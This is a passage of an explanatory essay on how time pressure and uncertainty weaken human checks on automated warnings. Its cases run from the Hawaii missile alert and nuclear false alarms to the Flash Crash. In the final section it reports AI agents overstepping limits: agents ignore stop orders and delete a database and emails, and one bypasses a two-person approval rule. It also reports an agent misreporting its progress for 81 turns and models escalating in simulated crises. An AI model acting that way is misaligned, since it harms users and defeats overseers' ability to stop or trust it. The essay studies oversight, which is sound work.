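| 8:19 | Tulsi Gabbard, who represented Hawaii in Congress, announces on Twitter that it is a false alarm |
| 8:20 | The agency announces the same on Facebook and Twitter |
| 8:45 | The agency sends a correction through the state's alert system |

Officials knew within three minutes that something was wrong, but the correction took another 35 minutes. The Hawaii National Guard contacted US Pacific Command, which confirmed that nobody had launched a missile, and Gabbard checked with the Guard before she posted. Until the correction came at 8:45, people could learn that there was no missile only if they happened to look at social media or heard it from someone who had.

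Cancelling the alert kept it from reaching more phones but sent nothing to the phones that already had it. The agency had not planned for a false alert, so it had no correction ready and no procedure for sending one. Hawaii's investigators blamed poor management controls, badly designed software and human factors for both the alert and the slow correction, according to NPSTC's *FCC, Hawaii Issue Reports on False Alert*.

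The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the American alert systems, found that the employee had failed to hear or understand that the exercise was a test and believed that the threat was real, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*. In the terms used earlier, this was a mistake and not a slip, because he meant to send the alert and didn't just click the wrong button. A prompt asking whether he really wanted to send it therefore couldn't have helped.

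After the false alert, the agency required two people to activate and verify every test and every real missile warning, according to the Hawaii Department of Defense's *FAQs Related to the Ballistic Missile False Alert* (2018). As with face matches, a second person helps only if she doesn't make the same mistake as the first. The rule may also delay a genuine warning, when people have only minutes to find shelter.

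The two-person rule also doesn't speed up corrections. Corrections need their own check, because wrongly telling people that a real attack was a false alarm would bring them out of their shelters. In Hawaii, Pacific Command could provide that check, but the agency still needed a prewritten message and someone on duty with the authority to send it.

### Cardiac arrest on the telephone

When someone's heart stops, an emergency dispatcher has to recognise it from what a frightened caller says, send an ambulance and explain how to give chest compressions. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether software could help. The program analysed emergency calls in Copenhagen and estimated every second the probability that the patient was in cardiac arrest.

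Over 16 months, the program processed 169,049 calls and flagged 5,847. The researchers randomly divided 5,242 of the flagged calls into two groups. In one group, a conspicuous alert appeared on the dispatcher's main screen, while in the other the program recorded the alert without showing it. The main analysis covered the 654 calls that a national registry later confirmed as cardiac arrests and that met the other criteria.

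| Result | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Arrests the dispatcher recognised | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | About 1.7 minutes | About 1.7 minutes |
| Calls with instructions for chest compressions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. But the program's alerts came an average of 20 seconds before the dispatchers in that group recognised the arrest. In 22 calls, the program displayed a correct alert but the dispatcher never recognised the arrest.

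The trial does not rule out a benefit from the alerts. The researchers chose the number of calls to detect a difference of 10 percentage points, but dispatchers who saw no alert already recognised 90.5% of the arrests, so a gain that large was impossible. Calculations from the counts in the table show that the results are compatible with anything from a small loss to a gain of about 7 points. The trial also included only arrests that the program had flagged, which were probably easier to recognise than the rest. Across all 1,110 eligible arrests, dispatchers recognised 77.5% and the program 85%. Dispatchers who had seen alerts in some calls may also have learned from them and done better in calls without alerts.

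These dispatchers often did not accept the alerts readily enough, which is the opposite of automation bias. They had some reason to doubt them. Cardiac arrests made up only 0.66% of the calls and, as with other alarms for rare events, most of the alerts (about 82%) were false. Dispatchers also could not see what had prompted an alert, because the program gave no explanations, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out.

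Most alerts are wrong, but a nearly one in five chance of cardiac arrest is high when a dispatcher is deciding whether to send help. Blomberg and colleagues calculated that if dispatchers had followed every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances, an increase of 2.7%. That is about 28 extra ambulances for each additional arrest recognised. The trial can't show how many of those patients would have survived.

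A city could let the alert send the ambulance while the dispatcher goes on asking questions, if it thinks this is worthwhile. If she finds that the patient is breathing normally, she can call the ambulance back. A delay in her decision then does less harm. The main drawback is that an ambulance on its way to a false alarm may be unavailable when someone else needs it, so the city would also need some spare vehicles.

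Blomberg and colleagues suggest training dispatchers to follow the alerts more often and making the program more specific, so that fewer alerts are false. Fewer false alerts would make the training easier to justify. If dispatchers followed more alerts but the program stayed the same, they would spend more of their time on patients whose hearts had not stopped.

### A flood in the night

On 4 July 2025, a flash flood in central Texas killed at least 135 people, most of them in Kerr County. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service's Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026), the Guadalupe River at Hunt rose from about 10 feet around 3:00 a.m. to 37.5 feet by 5:10 a.m.

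At 1:14 a.m., the National Weather Service sent the first warning to phones in the area, including Hunt, where the river reached flood stage 106 minutes later. Kerrville, about nine and a half miles downstream, had only 26 minutes between its first phone warning and the flood.

As the river rose, the forecasters could not see how bad the flood was. Readings from the river gauges arrived every 15 minutes and were 6 or 7 minutes old by then, so the latest one could be about 22 minutes out of date. At Hunt, the river rose by an average of nearly 5 feet every 22 minutes that morning. There were no gauges further up the river's South Fork, where several hundred children were asleep at a summer camp. From about 3:38, forecasters telephoned the county for eyewitness reports. At 4:03, they declared a flash flood emergency, their most urgent kind of warning, based on radar and rain gauges. They did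 not reach the sheriff's office until 4:32 or the emergency management coordinator until 6:19.

Kerr County could also send its own alerts through CodeRED, a system for residents who had signed up. At 4:22, a firefighter asked a dispatcher to use it to tell people in Hunt to find higher ground. She said a supervisor had to approve it, according to recordings reviewed by CBS News. A sergeant approved it at 4:23, but the alert did not go out until 5:01, according to the sheriff's timeline in Click2Houston's *Kerr County Sheriff details response timeline for deadly July 4 floods* (2025). Records obtained by The Texas Tribune show a CodeRED alert at 4:40, which reached 1,113 users. The approval took one minute, and sending the alert took another 17 or 38 minutes, depending on the account.

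The approval step was therefore not the main cause of the delay, and removing it would have saved only a minute. Between 4:22 and 5:01, the two dispatchers on duty handled 19 calls for help and 168 radio messages, or one call or message about every 12 seconds. Neither could have written and sent the alert without making someone in danger wait. A third person with no calls to answer might have saved half an hour.

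More time had passed before anyone asked for the alert. The firefighter requested it more than three hours after the first federal warning and 52 minutes after a family had called from their roof. The sheriff was asleep until about 4:20. The emergency coordinator was ill in bed with no stand-in, and the county judge, who heads the county government, was away, according to the Texas Senate and House General Investigating Committees' *Report on the Camp Mystic Flood Disaster of July 4, 2025* (2026). The county's emergency plan called for "High Readiness" after a flash flood warning, which could include evacuating low-lying areas, but nobody awake had taken charge of carrying it out.

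It is hard to say how many lives an earlier CodeRED alert would have saved. CodeRED reached only subscribers, and many of their phones had already received the federal warnings. At Camp Mystic, where 25 children, two counsellors and a director died, an alert could not have reached the cabins directly, because campers and counsellors were not allowed phones there.

The camp depended on one person's decision. Under its written plan, campers were to stay in their cabins during a flood and wait for instructions. The co-executive director, Dick Eastland, was awake and monitoring the weather, but he did not begin evacuating the cabins until about 3:00. The committees concluded that until then all the campers could have walked the short distance to higher ground. Some counsellors later led their campers out without waiting to be told. Others were still waiting in their cabins when the water became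 too deep to walk through.

If the camp had had a standing rule to walk uphill at every flash flood warning, nobody would have had to decide whether to evacuate that night. Leading hundreds of children through a storm in the dark is risky, and most warnings don't end in disaster. But Texas's state climatologist found only two flash flood warnings that applied to the camp during its summer seasons between October 2007 and July 2025, so following the rule would have meant perhaps two interrupted nights in nearly 18 years. A needless evacuation is also easy to undo, because the children can walk back.

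### Epidemics and the reporting lag

Health officials in an epidemic have days to think, but their data are far older than readings from a river gauge. People fall ill some days after they catch a disease, see a doctor later, and then wait for a test result, so today's reported cases reflect infections from a week or two ago.

Suppose (all the figures in this example are invented) that new infections double every 4 days and that each one appears in the official figures 12 days later. On the day the government sees 100 new cases, infections have doubled three more times, so about 800 people are catching the disease each day. In general, with a doubling time *D* and a reporting lag *L*,

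current infections = reported cases × 2^(*L*/*D*).

The government acts that same day, and its measures work immediately. New infections stop growing and start to halve every 8 days.

| Days after the measures begin | New infections that day | Cases reported that day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 100 |
| 4 | 566 | 200 |
| 8 | 400 | 400 |
| 12 | 283 | 800 |
| 20 | 141 | 400 |
| 28 | 71 | 200 |

For 12 days, the official figures keep doubling although the epidemic is shrinking. On day 8, reported cases, still rising, equal actual infections, which are falling. A government that judges its measures by reported cases will conclude in the second week that they have failed. If it then adds harsher ones, it repeats the error of the people in the delay experiments described earlier, who ordered again before their first order had arrived.

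Waiting for clearer evidence can do much more harm. If the government acts on day 0, about 9,000 more people catch the disease before the epidemic dies out. If it waits a week, infections climb to about 2,700 a day before falling, and the total is about 42,000. Nobody can undo the extra 33,000 infections. The government may have used that week sensibly, for example to check whether the rise came only from more testing, but it has to weigh what it learned against those infections.

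Acting on a false signal also does harm. If the rise did come from more testing, closing the schools needlessly deprives children of weeks of lessons, and parents may be less willing to comply when a real epidemic arrives. Very recent figures can also hide a real rise. If officials count cases by the day people fell ill, the last few days always look low because many of those cases have not yet been reported, and a minister may mistake this for a decline. Statisticians can estimate the missing cases from past delays, but the estimate is least reliable when a surge overwhelms the laboratories and lengthens the delays.

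A government can gain time by measuring earlier signs of infection, such as traces of a virus in sewage. If that cut the lag from 12 days to 8 and the government acted at the same number of detected cases, it would act 4 days sooner and halve the number of later infections. It could achieve the same without new measurements by agreeing in advance to act at 50 reported cases instead of 100. At the lower threshold it would more often react to a rise that would have stopped by itself, so it should start with measures that it can lift quickly and that do little harm if they prove unnecessary.

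## How time compression and uncertainty remove the conditions

Time compression is a shortening of the time between the first sign of an event and the last useful moment to act. A government that waits a week in an epidemic allows more infections, but it can still decide that the wait is worth it. When a decision has to be made within minutes, people can't choose to wait, and they have too little time to check what a machine reports. If the situation is also uncertain, they have nothing to check the report against.

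### What people drop first

Suppose an officer has to approve each alert before a system acts on it. A proper review takes her 10 minutes (the figures are invented): 1 to read the alert, 5 to compare it with other sources, 3 to work out what else could explain it, and 1 to approve or reject it. If her commander allows her 5 minutes, she will probably drop the comparison. If he allows 2, she can only read the alert and approve it.

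When time is short, a reviewer drops checking first because the process continues without it. If 19 of 20 alerts are correct, skipping the check makes no difference for those 19, and she may never learn that the twentieth was wrong. She can't skip approval because the system waits for it, so she still approves each decision as the time shrinks, but checks less before doing so. The log will show her name beside the decision whether she took ten minutes or two, and the difference will be visible only if it also records when she opened the alert.

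Experienced people can sometimes skip steps safely. The fire commanders studied by the psychologist Gary Klein often recognised a familiar kind of fire and acted on the first workable plan, without comparing options. They had learned to do this from many real fires, and nobody has comparable experience of missile attacks.

### The Patriot shootdowns

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

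In that minute the crew had little to check the classification against. The signal that should have identified the Tornado as friendly was probably not working. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider airspace. They had also learned in training to react quickly and trust the system. According to the inquiry, if the crew had held their fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

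Ten days later, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic. Such automation suits a heavy missile attack, but in this war there were about 41,000 friendly flights, and Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles. Because nearly everything the crews saw was friendly, even a low rate of misclassification could mean that a large share of the apparent threats were false.

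The first crew had reason to fire, because waiting could have killed them if a real anti-radiation missile had been coming. Their superiors could have done more to prevent the error by not letting the battery fire on its own authority until it had proper communications.

### Twenty seconds a target

The most widely quoted review time in AI-assisted targeting comes from an April 2024 investigation by the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. Israeli intelligence officers, speaking anonymously, said that the army used a program called Lavender to mark suspected members of armed groups in Gaza. They said that early in the war an officer might spend about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. They also said that the army knew the program was wrong in about 10% of cases.

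The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorists, described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The 20-second figure rests on anonymous testimony and may be more accurate for some officers or weeks than for others.

If the testimony is accurate, the check could not have caught most of the errors that mattered. By confirming that the target is a man, an officer can reject a woman the program marked by mistake, but he can't tell whether a man belongs to an armed group, which is what the program was supposed to establish. Another 20 seconds would hardly help him unless he used them to examine different evidence.

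American forces also use AI in planning. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* reports that most of the US military now uses Claude, an AI model, daily in combination with Maven, a military data-analysis system. War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* adds that the Pentagon used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in Iran. Daily use doesn't show how long people spend on each target, so it isn't evidence that they approve targets as a formality.

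### When nobody knows the right answer

More time would not have helped the payment clerk if the supplier had been unsure of its own account number. Sometimes the answer exists but nobody can reach it yet. For example, a missile is either in the air or not, and everyone will know which within half an hour. A prediction that a missile will be launched is harder to check. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes American interest in "left of launch" operations, which aim to stop a missile before it takes off, and the growing use of AI to predict launches. If software predicts that a country will fire a missile tomorrow and an enemy destroys the launchers tonight, no missile will fly whether the prediction was right or wrong, so the attackers would count even a false prediction as a success.

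Uncertainty also makes it hard to know how often a system is wrong. In the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024), Michael Klare and Xiaodon Liang point out that real data on nuclear operations are scarce, so developers would have to train warning software on simulated attacks. The software could learn patterns that exist only in the simulations. Engineers can test it on further simulations, but it will pass those tests if they share the same mistaken assumptions.

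A reviewer who can't work out the right answer will also struggle to justify an override, which gives her one more reason to let a doubtful output stand.

### What a deadline does to the decision

Suppose that a warning has probability *p* of being real. If people act on it and it is false, they do harm *C*. If they don't act and it is real, they suffer a loss *M* that acting would have prevented. The expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*)*C*, and the expected cost of not acting is *pM*, so they should act if

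*p* > *C* / (*C* + *M*).

The earlier rule for a stop button was slightly different because a stop costs the same whether or not there is an error.

If a needless walk uphill does 1 unit of harm and a missed flood does 99, campers should leave their cabins when the chance of a flood exceeds 1%. For nuclear retaliation the threshold is very high, because *M*, the harm of failing to respond to a real attack, is smaller than it first appears. *M* consists mainly of the weapons a country would lose on the ground and whatever deterrence depends on them. It excludes the destruction of the country's cities, because firing back doesn't stop missiles that are already on their way. *C*, the harm of responding to a false alarm, is that of a nuclear war nobody had started. If *C* is 999 times *M*, leaders should launch only if they are more than 99.9% sure the attack is real.

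The rule assumes that people must choose now, but often, as with the redwood forest, they do better to wait for more evidence. For a warning where *C* is 100, *M* is 300 and *p* is 0.4 (again, invented figures), acting has an expected loss of 60 and not acting has one of 120. But if a reliable second report will arrive in 10 minutes, and people can still act after 15, they should wait, because they will learn the truth in time to avoid both losses.

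If the deadline is 8 minutes instead, the second report comes too late. Waiting for evidence that arrives after the deadline is the same as deciding not to act, so the best they can do is act at an expected loss of 60, knowing that 60% of warnings like this one are false. This happens even though the evidence is no worse and the people are no less careful than before.

A higher standard of evidence takes longer to meet. Suppose that after a first alarm the odds of a real attack are 1 to 1,000, and that leaders want odds of 1,000 to 1 before they launch. The odds must therefore rise by a factor of a million. If each independent sensor report is 100 times as likely in a real attack as in a false alarm, leaders need three reports, since 100 × 100 × 100 is one million. At 4 minutes per report, that takes 12 minutes. Leaders who have only 10 minutes must either lower their standard or not launch.

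### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, a test scenario entered the live warning display at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, and screens showed a mass Soviet missile attack. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of memos for President Carter, reports that people could see more than 200 missiles approaching from submarines on the display. They could also see that the launch-detection satellites were working normally and had detected no launches, and that the radars were working and had found no missiles from submarines.

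Officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed such contradictions within a minute. An emergency conference concluded in less than six minutes that the attack was not real. By then, ten fighters had taken off, along with the president's airborne command post, which left without him, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

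Six minutes was fast, but it left little margin. In another false alarm a month earlier, a warning system had reported a single missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. William Odom, an aide to the national security adviser, later wrote that the call had made him wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes" (National Security Archive, *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*, 2022). The archive's 2012 account puts the president's time to decide on retaliation at three to seven minutes.

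In June 1980, NORAD's computers twice sent false reports of missile launches. The messages normally gave the number of missiles as 000, but some of the zeros changed to 2s, so they reported 2 missiles and then 200. Bomber crews started their engines. The satellites and radars showed nothing unusual, and commanders called off the alert.

The duty officers could reject the warning without understanding the fault. Engineers blamed the June alarms on a 46-cent chip, but they couldn't make it fail again in tests. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that months of work had not reproduced the November failure either. The officers had rejected the warning in minutes because the satellites and radars sent them information by routes that bypassed the faulty display.

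Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told Carter that the November incident was reassuring because people had been able to override the computers' mistakes, but warned him to expect more false alarms. According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan is less confident. If the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same moment, or the two countries had been in a serious crisis, the other evidence might have looked less reassuring and officers might have gone further.

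Even the precautions were risky. Starting the bombers' engines keeps the planes from being caught on the ground, and the step is reversible because crews can switch the engines off. But Soviet officers could have taken it for preparation to attack and put their own forces on alert. When reporters asked the Pentagon whether such a chain reaction could happen, an official said only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

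### Five missiles in 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker near Moscow that checked warnings from Soviet satellites when they reported one American missile launch, then more, up to five. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) argue in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that the false alarm probably came from sunlight bouncing off high clouds above a missile base in Montana, at an angle that made the clouds as bright to the satellite as a rocket's exhaust.

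Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. He decided in less than five minutes and spent the first 15 seconds in shock, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2000). He thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellite system, and ground radars had detected nothing, as Physics Today notes.

The lack of radar detections was weaker evidence of a false alarm than it sounds. Forden and colleagues say that the radars could give as much as 15 minutes' warning, and that the Soviet Union had added satellites to extend this to perhaps 30. The radars would therefore also have shown nothing for about the first 15 minutes of a real attack. Petrov made his decision about ten minutes before they could have settled the matter.

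Petrov was therefore in a worse position than the American officers in 1979. Their sensors were working and only the display was wrong, so they could check one against the other immediately. Petrov's only working view of the launch sites came from the satellite system that had made the mistake, so he had to judge from what he expected an attack to look like. That reasoning would have failed at NORAD, where the false attack was as large as anyone would expect a real one to be because it came from a test scenario.

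The common claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war is probably too strong. The warning may have gone to the general staff automatically, and other officers would have assessed it before any leader did. Chatham House argues that confirming the alarm could have led to a preliminary command, which would have made the forces ready to receive a launch order. Soviet plans at the time seem to have called for retaliation only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If so, the Soviet Union had longer to find the error than Petrov could have known. He did not know what his superiors would do with a confirmation, and he was right to report his doubts.

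The Soviet Union appears to have later added a satellite that watched the American missile fields from a second angle. Forden and colleagues point out that reflected sunlight can't blind both views at the same time. The second view gave later officers a comparison that Petrov lacked, early enough for them to use it.

### Launch on warning

Launching on warning means firing nuclear missiles when sensors indicate an attack, before any enemy warhead has exploded. The United States has kept this option since 1979 to deter an enemy from trying to destroy its missiles in their silos. Under what it calls launch under attack, the silo-based missiles have to leave within 30 minutes of a reliable warning, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*. The launch sequence takes at least 5 minutes, which leaves at most 25 for detection, assessment, reaching the president and the decision.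 Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, estimated in The Japan Times (2017) that the president would have at most 10 minutes to decide.

Those 10 minutes can fall in the middle of the night, and waking, briefing and persuading the president uses up part of the same total. If the assessment runs late, the president has less time, because the warheads' arrival time is fixed.

Supporters of the policy reply that the president doesn't have to use the option. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, they argue that other US nuclear forces would survive an attack, so a president can accept the loss of the silo missiles and retaliate later. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that American missiles launch automatically, but it also lowers *M*. The more certain a president is that submarines could still strike back tomorrow, the less reason there is to launch on a warning that may be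 false. That leaves the deterrence argument, that an enemy may be more tempted to attack silos if it expects the missiles to stay in them.

James Winnefeld, a retired admiral, wrote for the Carnegie Endowment (2019) that the time pressure could lead a president to respond to a false warning or fail to respond to a real attack. He proposed that the president be able to order a delayed response, an option he called "decide under attack". Congress had also asked for a study of ways to give the president more time, and Chambers, Warden and colleagues carried it out in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*.

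A delayed response comes close to a safe stop. It gives leaders time to check whether the warning is true, but only if the submarines, communications and somebody with the authority to give orders all survive, which a government has to pay for in advance.

### What AI could add to a warning system

*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) summarizes a disagreement among scholars about how AI will affect the time leaders have to make decisions. Some expect AI to detect attacks earlier and more accurately, giving leaders longer to think. Others expect it to speed up events until a conflict escalates before people can intervene.

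Which of them is right depends partly on whether the time is now spent analyzing evidence or waiting for it, because AI can shorten only the analysis. In November 1979, people took almost six minutes to compare a display with their sensors, which software might do in seconds. In 1983, the delay came from the curve of the earth, which blocked the radars' view, and no analysis could have removed that delay.

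Faster assessment also gives leaders more time only if nobody else uses the minutes it saves. Suppose (with invented figures) that assessment takes 10 of the 25 minutes and software cuts it to 3. The president could have 7 more minutes, but staff may need some of them to work out why the software produced its result, or planners may come to expect faster decisions.

John Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, is more worried about false confidence. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), he accepts that AI may improve early warning but expects the risks of faster decisions to outweigh the benefits. Automation bias is especially dangerous in a crisis, when time is short and the information is ambiguous. He also warns that AI may shape a nuclear decision without being part of any nuclear system. An intelligence summary that a language model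 helped to write could reach the president unlabelled, and he wants the government to require a label.

Combining sensor readings could do similar damage. In 1979, the officers found the error because they could check the satellites, radars and display separately. If software merges all three into one estimate, such as a 97% chance of attack, a person has less to check it against. Designers could avoid this by showing the separate readings beside the estimate, though an officer with three minutes may look only at the estimate.

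Deadlines may affect AI models as well. In a King's College London study described by Computer Weekly, three models played simulated nuclear crises. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when the researchers set explicit deadlines. Newer models may behave differently, and a game is a poor substitute for a real crisis, but the result is some evidence that software is not immune to time pressure.

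### Promises of human control

Since 2022, US policy has been to keep a "human in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States made a similar commitment in a joint paper that year. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan calls this an encouraging but non-binding consensus. He also notes that a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons was in a draft of the US declaration on military AI but not in the published version.

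In December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution calling for human control of nuclear command systems. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* reports that no nuclear-armed state supported it and that these states objected to its vague wording. On 19 November 2026, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin declared in Shenzhen that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reports that they gave no time frame and announced no arms-control commitments.

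These promises are worth having because they rule out the simplest way to lose control, which is to let a computer give the order. But like Article 14 of the AI Act, they fail to mention time. A president would count as in the loop even with only three minutes to approve a launch that other people and their software have recommended.

An Arms Control Association paper proposes going beyond a human in the loop by keeping early-warning systems separate from the systems that authorise a launch, so that a person has to carry the conclusion from one to the other. This adds a few seconds, but any sensor error would have to pass someone who might question it before it could lead to a launch order. To question it, that person would still need other evidence.

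Governments also have a motive to break such promises, because a threat is harder to dismiss as a bluff when the leader has given up the power to stop the launch. Schwartz and Horowitz asked British members of parliament and members of the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened nuclear war. They found some evidence, though it was not consistent across their studies, that people took the threat more seriously when a machine would carry it out.

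The Soviet Union partly automated nuclear retaliation with a system known as Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Once leaders had switched it on, it looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and checked whether the leadership could still communicate. If it detected explosions and the leadership was cut off, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker. One argument for such a system is that it reduces the risk of a mistaken launch, since leaders can ignore a doubtful warning if they know that retaliation will follow a real attack. But the outcome then depends on the sensors and the officer being right, and the officer cannot consult the leadership.

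### Why a market can stop

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour, in what became known as the Flash Crash. The joint report of the two federal market regulators traces it to a nervous market and one very large sale. A fund was using a program to sell about $4.1 billion of futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index. The program matched its pace to recent trading volume, regardless of price. As other programs bought and resold the contracts, volume rose, so the fund's program sold faster.

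The contracts lost more than 5% in about four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in them for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

The five-second pause was too short for anyone to diagnose the crash. It probably helped by holding back the next round of selling while buyers' orders arrived, although the sequence of events alone can't prove that it caused the recovery. Many individual shares kept falling after the futures had started to recover, and some traded at a cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices over 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier.

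Longer halts give people time to think. American exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, and again at 13%. Halts can backfire, because traders who see one coming may rush to sell before it starts. China introduced market-wide halts in January 2016 and suspended them within a week, after they closed the market early on two days.

A government that receives a missile warning has no such safeguard.

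| | Falling market | Missile warning |
|---|---|---|
| Who can order a pause | The exchange, for all its traders at once | Each government, for its own missiles only |
| What happens during the pause | Prices on that exchange stand still | If the attack is real, the missiles keep coming |
| What people can undo afterwards | They can cancel trades at absurd prices | Nobody can call back a ballistic missile |

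The exchange can stop a crash without knowing what caused it, because the harm comes from trades that pass through its computers. But a president who orders a five-minute pause stops only American missiles and uses up half of the ten minutes in Blair's estimate. Waiting is safe only if the country can lose its silos and still retaliate, and that ability must be in place before the alarm sounds.

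## AI agents and catastrophic risk: whether people can notice, stop and undo

An AI agent is a model that can use software tools to run commands, edit files, send messages and spend money. The time people have to correct its errors depends largely on how much it does between checks. If a person must approve each command, she can take as long as she likes because the agent waits for her. But if the agent runs overnight and she reads the result in the morning, she may learn of an error only after the harm is permanent.

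Agents have already done damage that people noticed too late or could not stop. Some researchers fear that far more capable systems could do harm that leaves nobody able to correct it.

### 695 incidents

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted 695 incidents from two public databases into twelve kinds of failure. They defined agents broadly, including systems from companion chatbots to coding agents with access to live systems. In low-autonomy incidents, the user took part in each of the agent's actions, while in high-autonomy incidents, the agent led and the user only delegated, approved or observed. Four of the twelve kinds bear directly on whether a person can notice, stop or undo a failure, and one incident can count under several of these four.

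| Failure | Low autonomy (453 incidents) | High autonomy (242 incidents) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or other people | 114 | 38 | 152 |
| People could see the problem but had no time to stop it | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| An attempt to stop the agent or take over from it failed | 25 | 17 | 42 |
| The people affected could not undo or properly repair the harm | 22 | 20 | 42 |

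Lack of time differs most between the two groups, appearing in about 1% of the low-autonomy incidents and 22% of the high-autonomy ones. The researchers draw no conclusion about how common each failure is in use, because the databases contain only reported incidents. Most of the high-autonomy incidents are also from recent years, so part of the difference may reflect newer products.

Another weakness of the count of unnoticed errors is that it omits errors nobody ever discovered. An error enters a database only after someone discovers it, so all 152 were eventually discovered.

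People may have only seconds to stop an agent, and it may not obey when told to stop. In April 2026, an agent deleted PocketOS's database and backups in about nine seconds. A director of alignment at Meta saw an agent start deleting her email inbox and repeatedly told it to stop from her phone, but it carried on. By the time she reached her computer and ended the program, more than 200 emails were permanently lost. She had noticed the error and made the right decision, but her order reached the agent only as another message. Lemkin's instructions to Replit's agent failed in the same way before his database was deleted. A reliable stop has to act on the program that runs the agent, without needing the agent to comply.

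An approval rule can fail too. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was fixing a bug and had inherited an engineer's access rights. Changes to live systems normally needed approval from two people, but those rights let Kiro bypass this rule, and it took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues conclude that what people can see, stop and undo depends on how a company sets up the agent as well as on the model. When a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, it bought a dozen for about $31. If the same model had only been allowed to report what it found, it would have given him a list.

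### Evidence that no agent used

Agents often produce evidence of their own errors. In the study of 95 failed runs mentioned earlier, Wang, Wen and colleagues found that in 72% of the runs, information contradicting the error appeared before the run failed. In 88% of those, no agent acted on it. In one run, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some files were. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply.

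A person would have spotted this quickly only if they had been reading along. The typical error occurred 18% of the way through a run, and the median delay before its visible result was 67% of the run. In a 45-minute run, that would mean an error after about 8 minutes and a visible result some 30 minutes later. An AI model did the labelling, and the runs were mostly test tasks, so these proportions are a rough guide to agents in real use.

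### How closely people watch

Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, asks by default before it runs a command or changes a file. Users accept 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Most of the requests may be harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Planted errors, as described earlier, could show how many harmful requests users let through.

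As users gain experience, they approve fewer actions one by one and instead monitor the agent, interrupting when needed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share exceeds 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users.

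Anthropic takes the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. That is plausible, but many of them have little to do with catching harmful errors. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). The interruption rate also doesn't measure how many errors users let pass.

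Other data suggest that people correct agents mostly after the fact. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, users interrupted the agent only 3.5% to 5.2% of the time but asked for corrections after about 46% of their prompts. Correcting afterwards works well for code, because programmers keep earlier versions, but badly when an agent sends emails or makes payments.

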